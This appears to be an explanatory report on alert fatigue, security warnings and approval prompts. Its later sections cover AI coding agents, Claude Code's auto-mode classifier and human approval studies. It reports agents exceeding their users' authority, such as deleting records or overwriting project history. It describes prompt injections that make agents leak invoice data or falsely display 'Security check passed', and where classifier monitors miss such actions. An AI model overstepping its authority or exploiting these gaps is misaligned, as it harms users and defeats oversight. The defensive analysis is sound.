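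This pattern is consistent with alert fatigue, but a nurse who has heard many alarms has probably also had a busier two hours. The film doesn't show whether the nurse has stopped believing the alarms or is occupied with another patient. More accurate alarms would do little for a nurse who already believes them and is busy elsewhere. Bonafide and colleagues called for research that also measures workload.

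### What security analysts mean by a false positive

Many organisations have a security operations centre, a team that monitors their systems and investigates alerts. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) first surveyed 20 people who worked in such centres. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The researchers then interviewed 21 people from seven centres. The paper's title comes from one lead analyst, who said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and that the team still had to look at them.

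Analysts in the interviews used "false positive" for two different things. In a false alarm, the tool reports a security event that didn't happen. In a benign trigger, the tool correctly finds what it was set to detect, but there is a legitimate reason for it. One centre received a flood of alerts about outdated versions of Java, a common software platform. The alerts were accurate, but many companies had chosen to accept the risk of running those versions. Another customer seemed to sell folding tables, and each sale set off an alert because "drop table" is also a command that attackers use to delete database tables.

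Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% are benign triggers. This is plausible, but it relies on a few analysts' impressions because nobody counted the alerts. The researchers also recruited participants through senior managers, and most of the centres were in the UK. Other estimates varied widely. One survey respondent said that one alert in 100 was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200.

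The distinction may help explain why studies disagree. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found in interviews that analysts didn't regard false positives as a major problem. An analyst who counts only malfunctions as false positives may honestly report few of them, even after a day of closing alerts that needed no action.

Benign triggers are likely to be common with AI agents. An agent that opens a file of passwords may be stealing them, or it may need one to finish the job its user gave it. A more sensitive detector can't distinguish these cases, because the action is the same in both. The responder needs to know what the user asked for. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues about similar gaps in their knowledge. One team investigated unusual network traffic before learning that coworkers had installed a new security tool without telling them.

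Some of the pressure to raise alerts is commercial. Companies that monitor other organisations' systems may pass on doubtful alerts to avoid looking incompetent or paying fines. This protects the monitoring company if an attack turns out to be real, but it leaves the customer to deal with the false alarms.

False alarms can also lead an organisation to switch off an automatic defence. Before criminals stole card data from the US retailer Target in 2013, its new detection software found their malware and raised an alarm. Staff in Bangalore escalated it to the security team in Minneapolis, which did not act. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had disabled that feature. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most security operations centres avoid automatic action because a false alarm could disrupt the business. They suggest that scepticism about alarms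 also explains why the Minneapolis team did not act, though this is harder to establish than that the team received the alarm.

### Can AI sort the alerts?

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) reports a study in which 12 employees of a security operations centre judged whether real alarms from their own workplace were true or false. They judged 83% of the alarms correctly, but rarely gave a correct justification.

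Some of this could be expertise that is hard to put into words. It could also be discounting, since an analyst who knows that most alarms are false can score well by dismissing nearly all of them. The 83% figure in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* combines real and false alarms, and telling expertise from discounting would require separate rates for each.

Only two of the 20 people in the 2022 survey used tools based on machine learning, but security companies now sell AI systems that sort alerts before a person sees them. In principle, these could help a great deal. Suppose such a system sorted the 1,009 alerts from the first example and removed 95% of the false ones but also 10% of the real ones. The responder would then receive about 59 alerts, roughly one in seven of them real. The responder could investigate that many properly and would see real attacks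 often enough to stay interested.

On average, the AI system removes one real attack, and nobody looks at it. Analysts who once had more alerts than anyone could handle now rely on the system to decide which ones to discard. If it works well for months, people will have less and less reason to check what it discards, and these conditions produce automation complacency. An attacker may also be able to influence the sorting through prompt injection, because a language model that reads log entries may be reading text that the attacker wrote.

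Explanations could help analysts check the AI system's decisions, but reading them takes time. *Too Much to Trust?* (2025) argues that analysts need explanations that are quick to read, relevant to the situation and easy to understand. Reading a long explanation of why each alert is harmless would take up much of the time that the sorting had saved. The explanation could also be persuasive but wrong, like the agents' fluent answers in HAT-Lab.

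### False warnings in the cockpit

An attacker can benefit from false alarms without causing them. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should tackle a building's alarm during working hours, when staff are used to hearing it go off by mistake. With GPS interference, the attacker's own signals cause the false alarms, although the attacker may be targeting something else, such as military drones.

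Newer ground-proximity warning systems on airliners compare the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and sound a "pull up" warning if high ground lies ahead. If GPS spoofing makes the aircraft appear to be near a mountain, the warning can sound when it is cruising miles above any terrain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency included false terrain warnings in a 2022 safety bulletin on satellite-navigation interference. In 2024, a working group organised by OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and other flight staff, warned that repeated false alerts were leading crews to distrust the system and sometimes to switch off its terrain function.

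At cruising height, the crew are right to distrust the warning, because an altimeter that works by air pressure shows that the ground is far below. Distrust becomes dangerous later, for example on a night approach among hills, when the same warning may be real. Airlines train pilots to climb as soon as they hear it, because they may have only seconds to spare. A pilot who has learned to check first behaves like the students with the false-alarm-prone aid, who nearly always responded to a real alarm but took more than a second longer. The problem can persist after the aircraft leaves the area of interference, because some equipment keeps using false data.

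Switching off the terrain function stops the false warnings and lets the crew concentrate. The older part of the system still works, because it measures height above the ground with a radio altimeter. But that instrument points downwards, so it gives little notice of a steep slope ahead. The crew also has to remember to switch the terrain function back on before descending, and no warning will sound if they forget.

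## Which integrity warnings and trust indicators do people heed?

People heed a warning that stops them and describes a danger far more often than they notice a missing sign of safety. Most of the evidence comes from research on web browsers, which have long shown warnings and padlocks to people busy with something else. This research also suggests that changing a warning's wording and layout can change what people do even if they understand it no better.

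### Bank customers and missing signs

For *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) gave 67 customers of one bank a few tasks on its website, such as looking up the date of their last statement. Most were students, none of them in computer science or engineering. The researchers made the connection look less safe with each of the last three logins.

The researchers first removed the padlock and "https", which show that the browser has an encrypted connection to the site. At the next login, they also replaced the picture that the customer had chosen for the bank to display above the password box with a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature, with "maintenance" misspelt. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without their picture. At the last login, customers saw a full-page warning about the site's security certificate, the file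 that proves a site's identity to the browser, and were advised to close the page.

| What customers saw | Entered their password | Entered it, among those using their own account |
|---|---|---|
| No padlock or "https" | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| No chosen picture either | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

Everyone encountered these clues in the same order, so the earlier ones may have made people warier by the time the warning appeared. The warning was also easier to notice because it blocked the password box, whereas people notice a missing padlock only if they remember that it should be there.

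The other participants played a fictional customer and used a test account. Of these, 22 of 35 (63%) went past the warning, compared with 36% of those using their own accounts. Telling some of the role-players that their character cared about security didn't make them more careful. Experiments with pretend risks may therefore make people look more careless than they are. This could also apply to recent work on AI agents, such as the web tasks in which Chen and colleagues gave participants a fictional identity to protect.

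### What millions of real warnings showed

*Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009) tested certificate warnings on 100 people in a laboratory. On a bank's website, 90% of people clicked through the warnings in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, and 55% clicked through the redesigned warning in Firefox 3. On a university library's website, where less was at stake, the figures were 95% for Firefox 2, 100% for Internet Explorer 7 and 60% for Firefox 3. Results like these persuaded many security specialists that ordinary users ignore warnings.

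Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, then measured how people responded to real warnings. They counted more than 25 million warnings over about two months, using anonymised reports from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share data with the browsers' makers. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through.

| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
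| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with the site's certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People turned back from most warnings of five of the six types. This contradicts the belief that users ignore all warnings, though people ignored Chrome's certificate warning as often as many of the warnings tested in laboratory studies. The Firefox certificate figure is the least reliable, because it comes from only about 11,000 warnings shown to people testing pre-release versions of the browser.

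The warnings had improved since the early experiments, many of which tested small signs that people could work around. In one of those experiments, which Akhawe and Felt review, researchers sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people. The attack fooled 90% of those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45% of those who saw its interrupting warning and none of those who saw Firefox's interrupting warning. By 2013, both browsers in the field study showed full-page warnings.

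Being in the laboratory also changed people's behaviour. When other researchers repeated the experiment from *Crying Wolf*, 46% of participants said they clicked through the warning because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

A click-through isn't always a mistake. The malware and phishing warnings relied on a list of sites that was very rarely wrong, so nearly everyone who continued past them took a real risk. Certificate warnings can mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but they also appear when a site's owner set up the server badly or forgot to renew a certificate. The field data couldn't separate these cases, so nobody knows how many of the 70.2% who continued in Chrome were wrong to do so.

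The gap between the browsers is also smaller than it looks. Firefox stored a user's decision to accept a faulty certificate, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. Her click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox, where she sees two warnings, and 90% in Chrome, where she sees ten. Chrome also gave users no way to open some important sites, such as PayPal, if their certificates were faulty. Firefox more often let users choose, and they would probably have been cautious there. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the two browsers.

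People also judge a warning by what they already think of the site. The click-through rate for Chrome's malware warning varied by week, from 11.2% to 24.9%. Akhawe and Felt suspect the rate varied because Chrome showed the warning even when the only dangerous item on a page came from another site, such as an advertisement. Visitors who trusted the main site may not have believed the warning. Firefox blocked the dangerous item without a warning. Users might also disbelieve an AI assistant that warns them about hidden text in a colleague's email, since they know the colleague but can't see the text.

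Some people appear to have thought about their decisions. Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about a certificate from an unrecognised issuer, but only 57.4% of those about an expired one. They also spent less time on warnings about an unrecognised issuer, which was the most common problem. Fatigue could explain this, but people may also have learned that this warning was usually harmless.

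Technical knowledge didn't reliably make people more cautious. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Linux may protect its users from some malicious software, but it doesn't stop them from typing a password into a fake site.

### A better warning that people still didn't understand

Google then tried to write a certificate warning that people would understand. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe replacing technical terms with the heading "Your connection is not private" and a sentence warning that attackers might steal passwords, messages or credit card numbers. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and put the unsafe one behind an "Advanced" link. They call this "opinionated design" because the layout promotes the safe choice even to people who don't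 read the text.

The new text in Google's redesigned browser warning largely failed to help people understand the threat. In short surveys with 7,537 responses, people were slightly better at identifying where the threat came from when they saw the new text, but they understood little of any browser's warning. The new layout worked much better, and the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62% after Google released the redesign.

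In signal detection terms, the redesign probably changed people's criterion more than their sensitivity (d'). More of them turned back, but they were little better at telling an attack from a badly configured server, so some of the additional people who turned back must have been leaving harmless sites. Google accepted this. Felt and colleagues wanted people to make an informed decision, but if that failed, they preferred to guide confused users to safety.

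This approach is sensible if people can easily do without the page. It works less well when the warning interrupts necessary work, because people have a strong reason to look for a way round it. An office worker who has to read a supplier's invoice today can't close it just because an assistant found suspicious text in it.

Making a warning harder to bypass has a smaller effect. Akhawe and Felt found no sign that extra clicks deterred people, and 84% of those who reached the last step of Firefox's certificate warning completed it. Later work cited by Felt and colleagues found that hiding or delaying the unsafe choice raised the share of people who heeded a warning by 2% to 15%, depending on the obstacle.

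### Why repeated warnings fade

Even a well-designed warning loses some of its effect through habituation, as people get used to seeing it. Anderson, Vance and colleagues studied this with fMRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. When people saw the same images again, activity in the visual-processing areas of their brains fell sharply, and it fell more for security warnings than for pictures of ordinary software. The researchers concluded that habituation comes from the way the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness.

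Habituation to warnings can begin almost immediately. In a later experiment, people's response had already dropped substantially by the second viewing, according to the abstract reproduced in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (Schneier, 2015). *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports that the same experiment tested a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance each time. People's brain activity and mouse movements both showed less habituation to it.

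This design is based on the theory that the brain stores a model of a stimulus and compares new stimuli with it. If they match, the person pays less attention. A red background or a sudden movement breaks the match. Of the 12 variations the researchers tried, a symbol, a red background, a jiggling movement and a zoom held attention best.

The changing warning might also lose its novelty, so the researchers needed to follow people for longer. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) found that it kept its advantage through a five-day experiment. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues report that attention partly recovered between working days, but not enough to offset the overall decline.

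They also ran a three-week field experiment to measure what people did, which brain scans can't show. Participants installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. By the end, people heeded the standard warnings much less often. Those who saw changing warnings also heeded them less over time, but the decline was slower, and they still heeded a high proportion after three weeks.

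This is the best evidence that varying a warning's appearance affects behaviour, but it covers only three weeks, and people use workplace tools for much longer. Changing a warning's colour also doesn't make it more accurate, so it doesn't address discounting. If real warnings look different every time, people may also find it harder to recognise a fake one.

### Why Chrome dropped the padlock

People may notice a browser's padlock icon and wrongly conclude that the site's owner is honest. The padlock shows only that the browser has an encrypted connection to the site named in the address bar, so others on the network can't easily read or alter the traffic. A criminal can register a misleading address, obtain a valid certificate for it and receive stolen passwords over an encrypted connection.

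The value of any sign depends on how much more often it appears on honest sites than on dishonest ones:

odds that a site is honest, after seeing the sign = odds before × P(sign | honest) / P(sign | dishonest)

If half of honest sites have a padlock but only one in 20 phishing sites does, seeing a padlock multiplies the odds that a site is honest by ten. If 95% of both have one, seeing it does not change those odds. The web moved toward the second case as certificates became free and easy to obtain.

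Google announced in May 2023 that Chrome would replace the padlock with a neutral settings icon, and made the change that September. It explained that encryption had become normal and that nearly all phishing sites used it, so they displayed the padlock too. In Google's 2021 research, only 11% of participants correctly understood what the padlock meant. After the change, Chrome no longer drew attention to encrypted connections but still marked unencrypted pages as "Not secure".

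Browsers can't warn about every dangerous site, because no list of dangerous sites is complete. People who are used to warnings may assume that a site without one is safe, which is the reliance that Meyer described in alarm systems. But when a browser does detect a danger, a warning can interrupt the user at the right moment, whereas a mark of safety works only if the user looks for it every time and refuses to go on without it.

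An attacker can also defeat a mark of safety in several ways. The simplest is to leave it out and offer an excuse, as the researchers did with the bank customers' pictures. A more effective way is to relay messages between the customer and the real bank, fetch the picture from the bank and display it, which would falsely reassure the customer. Banks had made this worse by telling customers that the picture proved the site was genuine. One participant in the 2007 experiment ignored the certificate warning because the right picture appeared afterwards.

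Where a sign appears therefore matters. A web page can display a copy of any picture, but it normally can't control the browser's address bar. In chat interfaces, the boundary between content and trusted controls is harder to see. If an injected instruction makes an assistant write "Security check passed" at the top of its answer, the words appear in the same place and style as the rest of the answer. A warning about an AI agent is more trustworthy if separate software displays it where the agent can't write.

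### What the signs in AI products certify

AI products use several signs that invite the same mistake as the padlock.

| Sign | What it certifies | What a user might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | The product sometimes makes mistakes | Nothing is wrong with this particular answer |
| Confidence score | The system's estimate that its answer is right | The information behind the answer is genuine |
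| Label on a risky feature | The provider thinks the feature adds risk | Features without a label are safe |
| Warning of suspected prompt injection | A detector found something that resembles an attack | Without a warning, there is no attack |
| Content Credentials | Someone signed a record of the file's origin, and the file still matches it | What the picture shows is true |

**Disclaimers** are the weakest of these signs, because they apply equally to every answer. In HAT-Lab, people who saw only a disclaimer noticed fewer attacks than those who saw reminders or alerts. The habituation research suggests that people would soon stop noticing a permanent line of small print, even if they read it once.

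**Confidence displays** can vary from one answer to the next, which makes them more informative. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own. People who saw the model's usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of its answers. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

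A confidence display helps with ordinary errors, but a system can be confidently wrong about tampered data. In one HAT-Lab task, a hidden instruction changes how an assistant scores a depression questionnaire. A high confidence score in that case may mean only that the assistant followed the instruction without difficulty. To warn the user, the display would need information about whether someone had altered the questionnaire, and the model may not have it.

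**Risk labels** describe a feature before anything has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in February that some features of ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and the coding assistant Codex would carry the label "Elevated Risk". In Codex, the label appears on the settings screen where a developer gives the agent internet access, with an explanation of the risks and when access is appropriate.

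The user sees the label before turning the feature on, which is a good time to inform that decision. The label is poorly suited to revealing an attack, which may come weeks later when the settings screen is closed. OpenAI will remove a label once it decides that new safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use. A missing label therefore reflects OpenAI's judgment about a feature and doesn't show that a particular web page or email is safe. The announcement includes no test of how users interpret the label.

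**Restricted modes** depend less on users' interpretation. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations at the same time, and began extending it to personal accounts in June 2026. The mode turns off or limits features that an attacker could use to send data out of ChatGPT, including Deep Research, Agent Mode and live web access. Browsing uses stored copies of pages, so no request leaves OpenAI's network. The employee in the ShadowLeak example couldn't have started the task in this mode, so they wouldn't have needed to notice the hidden text.

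The name "Lockdown Mode" could still mislead people. The mode mainly restricts where information can go, so a malicious instruction in a stored web page might still distort an answer. Workplace administrators can also allow particular apps and actions, so two employees using the mode may have different protection. The mode removes some of the most useful features, which gives people a reason to switch it off. OpenAI described it in February as unnecessary for most users.

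**Warnings of suspected prompt injection** resemble certificate warnings more than malware warnings, because detection is often uncertain. An email that contains instructions for an AI assistant may be an attack, a newsletter about prompt injection or a colleague's harmless request. Browsers block a connection when an attack is certain and let the user decide when it is not. The same approach would suit AI agents, but the user needs evidence to decide. A message that identifies the suspicious passage and the data at risk gives the user something to check, which people who saw HAT-Lab's alert often lacked.

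### Content Credentials and the origin of a file

Content Credentials work like certificates for pictures, video and other files. A camera, editing program or AI image generator attaches a record of how it made or changed the file and signs the record cryptographically. If someone later alters the file without updating the record, software can detect the mismatch. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies.

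A picture's provenance record can be accurate even when the picture misleads. A camera can validly sign a photograph of a screen displaying a fake, and an old photograph with a valid record can have a false caption. People also can't infer much from a missing record, because many websites remove records from uploaded files and screenshots don't preserve them.

The signature is also only as reliable as the device that makes it. In September 2025, a photographer showed that the multiple-exposure function on Nikon's Z6III could make the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. Until then, anyone who checked such a picture would have seen a valid credential.

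Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested how 595 people in the US and UK responded to provenance records on social media posts. The records often made people doubt deceptive pictures, especially when a record showed that a picture combined several images. But when a record was incomplete or invalid, some people also stopped believing honest pictures, because they confused the reliability of the record with the truth of the picture. Web users had similarly confused an encrypted connection with an honest site.

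## Does asking people to approve each action catch dangerous ones?

Approval prompts catch few dangerous actions when they appear often and nearly all the requests are harmless. In a large test that the AI company Anthropic published in August 2026, people refused a clearly dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People have done much better in shorter tests where dangerous requests were common, so the low refusal rate is partly due to how often the software asks.

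### What a person needs to know to judge a prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent in Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. A shell command is a typed instruction that can do anything from listing files to deleting them. The developer sees the proposed action and allows or refuses it, and can also tell the agent to stop asking about similar commands.

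In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 had approval prompts. Sixteen let users limit which folders, networks or other resources the agent could reach, and 14 let them write standing rules. The review relied largely on public documentation, so it shows what companies say they offer, not how often people use these controls.

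To judge an approval prompt, a person has to understand the command and know what they authorised, what the command will affect and what the agent did earlier. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Cancelling a job is routine, so only someone who knew whose job it was could recognise the mistake.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the danger lies entirely in steps before the approval request. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note make the agent copy the raw invoice data into the report. The user then sees a prompt to approve sending the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable,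 so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt contained | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
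| The user's original instruction and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

These results give a sensitivity (d') of about 1.3 with the short description, 1.6 with the full log and 1.8 with the statement of consequences. More information therefore seems to have improved people's judgment as well as making them slightly warier. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

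Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. Careful review also takes time. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, and an agent can easily generate that many in a day.

### One dangerous command in a working session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran.

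Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action. The company published the totals and the number of times the classifier and the testers disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
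| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the classifier or the tester could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), only six more than the classifier alone (89.0%).

The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. A gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

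A person might add more than six if the software asked less often. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the research on habituation and rare targets, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between people who saw it early and people who saw it late. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomised when the command appeared.

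Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused ordinary commands. In everyday use, people refuse about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused ordinary commands at that rate throughout, their ability to tell dangerous commands from ordinary ones (d') would have fallen from about 0.9 early on to 0.2 after 50 prompts, when they would have been barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than an ordinary one. But if they also refused fewer ordinary commands as the session went on, they may only have become more willing to approve commands of both kinds.

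The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer working on a real project, because they had no code or data of their own to lose. In the 2007 bank experiment, people playing a role were also more willing to proceed despite a warning than people using their own accounts. But the testers may have been more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a change to its product. These factors probably don't explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how well an engineer would do when protecting their own company's database.

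### What a 97% approval rate means

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many users are approving by reflex, but the rate alone can't show this. The share of prompts that a person approves is:

approval rate = 1 − (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who approves everything without reading would approve 100%, a difference of only 0.1 percentage points. At a 97% approval rate, people refuse 30 times as many requests as a perfect reviewer would, presumably because many of the ones they refuse are unhelpful rather than dangerous.

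Anthropic contrasts this figure with the 39% of plans that users reject. A plan is the agent's written proposal for how to do a task, and developers often have opinions about how a task should be done. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked why they intervened in an agent's work, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The 39% figure is good evidence that people read plans, but rejecting a plan they dislike doesn't show that they would recognise a dangerous one.

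Developers' accounts of their own habits are more direct evidence of inattention. In the survey, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 36% for access to the internet and other outside services, and 21% for reading passwords or other sensitive files. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the others to often approve at least one type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%). Careful code review doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

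Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample isn't representative, though, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, rushed answers and other unreliable responses.

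Many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. It also found that 62% of users had used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. These users may have no check on the agent's actions unless an automated one is in place.

### Why people did better in shorter tests

A browser game produced a much higher detection rate than Anthropic's test. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports 409,000 decisions from over 40,000 plays, in which people approved or refused a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught 66.3% of the threats.

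About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, so players had good reason to be suspicious of each one. By contrast, a developer may approve hundreds of harmless commands before meeting a dangerous one, if they ever do. Players also refused many harmless commands, including 45% of routine requests to delete files from a previous build. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

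Time pressure probably had the opposite effect, because players may have missed threats that they would have caught with a few more seconds. Since the high threat rate and the time limit bias the result in opposite directions, we can't tell whether people at work would miss more than a third of threats or fewer.

Comparisons within the game are more useful because players faced the same conditions throughout. They missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of those that opened files outside the task, such as stored login details. They most often missed a command that ran a script stored in the project, failing to catch it 64.7% of the time. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that this script would send data to an outside address. As in the auditor example, players had to connect the request with something they had seen earlier.

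People also did fairly well in an experiment on everyday tasks such as email and shopping. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some people were asked to approve each action, some left the decisions to an AI model, and some wrote standing rules such as "never delete" or "ask before spending".

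The published counts imply that people asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones, while the model blocked about 54%, a difference that could be due to chance. People with standing rules blocked only about 40%. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never", so those rules still left them to decide each time. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

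| Test | Share of requests that were dangerous or unwanted | Share of these that people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of each action | 39% | About 60% |
| Browser game | About 34% | 66.3% |

People were far less likely to refuse a dangerous request in the test where such requests were rare. The tests also used different requests, people and prompts, so the table doesn't prove that rarity caused the difference. It does show that people can often recognise an action they shouldn't approve when they have reason to expect one.

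### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes how auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier. Some actions skip this check, including reading files and editing files inside the project. For the rest, the classifier examines the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. This makes it harder for a persuasive explanation or a prompt injection to influence the decision.

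The classifier's quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, which on its own would stop 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage reconsiders those blocks and reduces the share of harmless actions stopped to 0.4%, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had blocked.

When Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Because people's refusals helped to select the cases, the test can't show whether the classifier is better than people.

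In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found far worse results in an independent test called AmPermBench, described in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling a user's old jobs when other people had similar jobs. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them exceeded the user's authority. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81.0%), including 51 file edits that never reached the classifier. The classifier examined the other 91 unauthorised actions and allowed 64 of them (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 legitimate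 actions it examined (31.9%).

The 81% and 17% rates measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side to find out where auto mode fails. Deleting old files from storage, one of the four types of task in their test, accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. The 11% miss rate in the tester study came from an easier set, because Anthropic had chosen clearly dangerous commands. AmPermBench had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better on the same requests.

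The AI safety company Apollo Research has since attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic used some of them to improve it. The miss rate across all the examples, including the ones Anthropic used, then fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks are also unlike ordinary work, so 7% isn't the rate a typical user should expect.

Anthropic's prompt-injection results are limited evidence of how well the classifier works. Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack the agent in auto mode, and none succeeded against the three newest Claude models tested. But only 0.09% of attacks on those models succeeded without auto mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to stop. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, welcomed the results but asked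 for more independent confirmation. He suggested that a malicious software package might still get past auto mode if installing it looked like a normal part of the task.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review in May and June 2026. The AI took a severely harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

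The comparison also depends on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose each mode had 10 severe incidents in 10,000 sessions, but the system flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions. The rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the modes were equally safe.

### Should a classifier replace the person?

The best argument for replacing routine approval is that it provides little protection. In the tester study, people approved 910 dangerous commands and the classifier allowed 116. An agent in auto mode would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands of this kind before more got through than people approved. Auto mode does encourage people to give agents more work, but Anthropic reports that its business customers who adopted it completed only about 25% more code changes. The classifier's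 blocking rate also stayed the same however long the session lasted.

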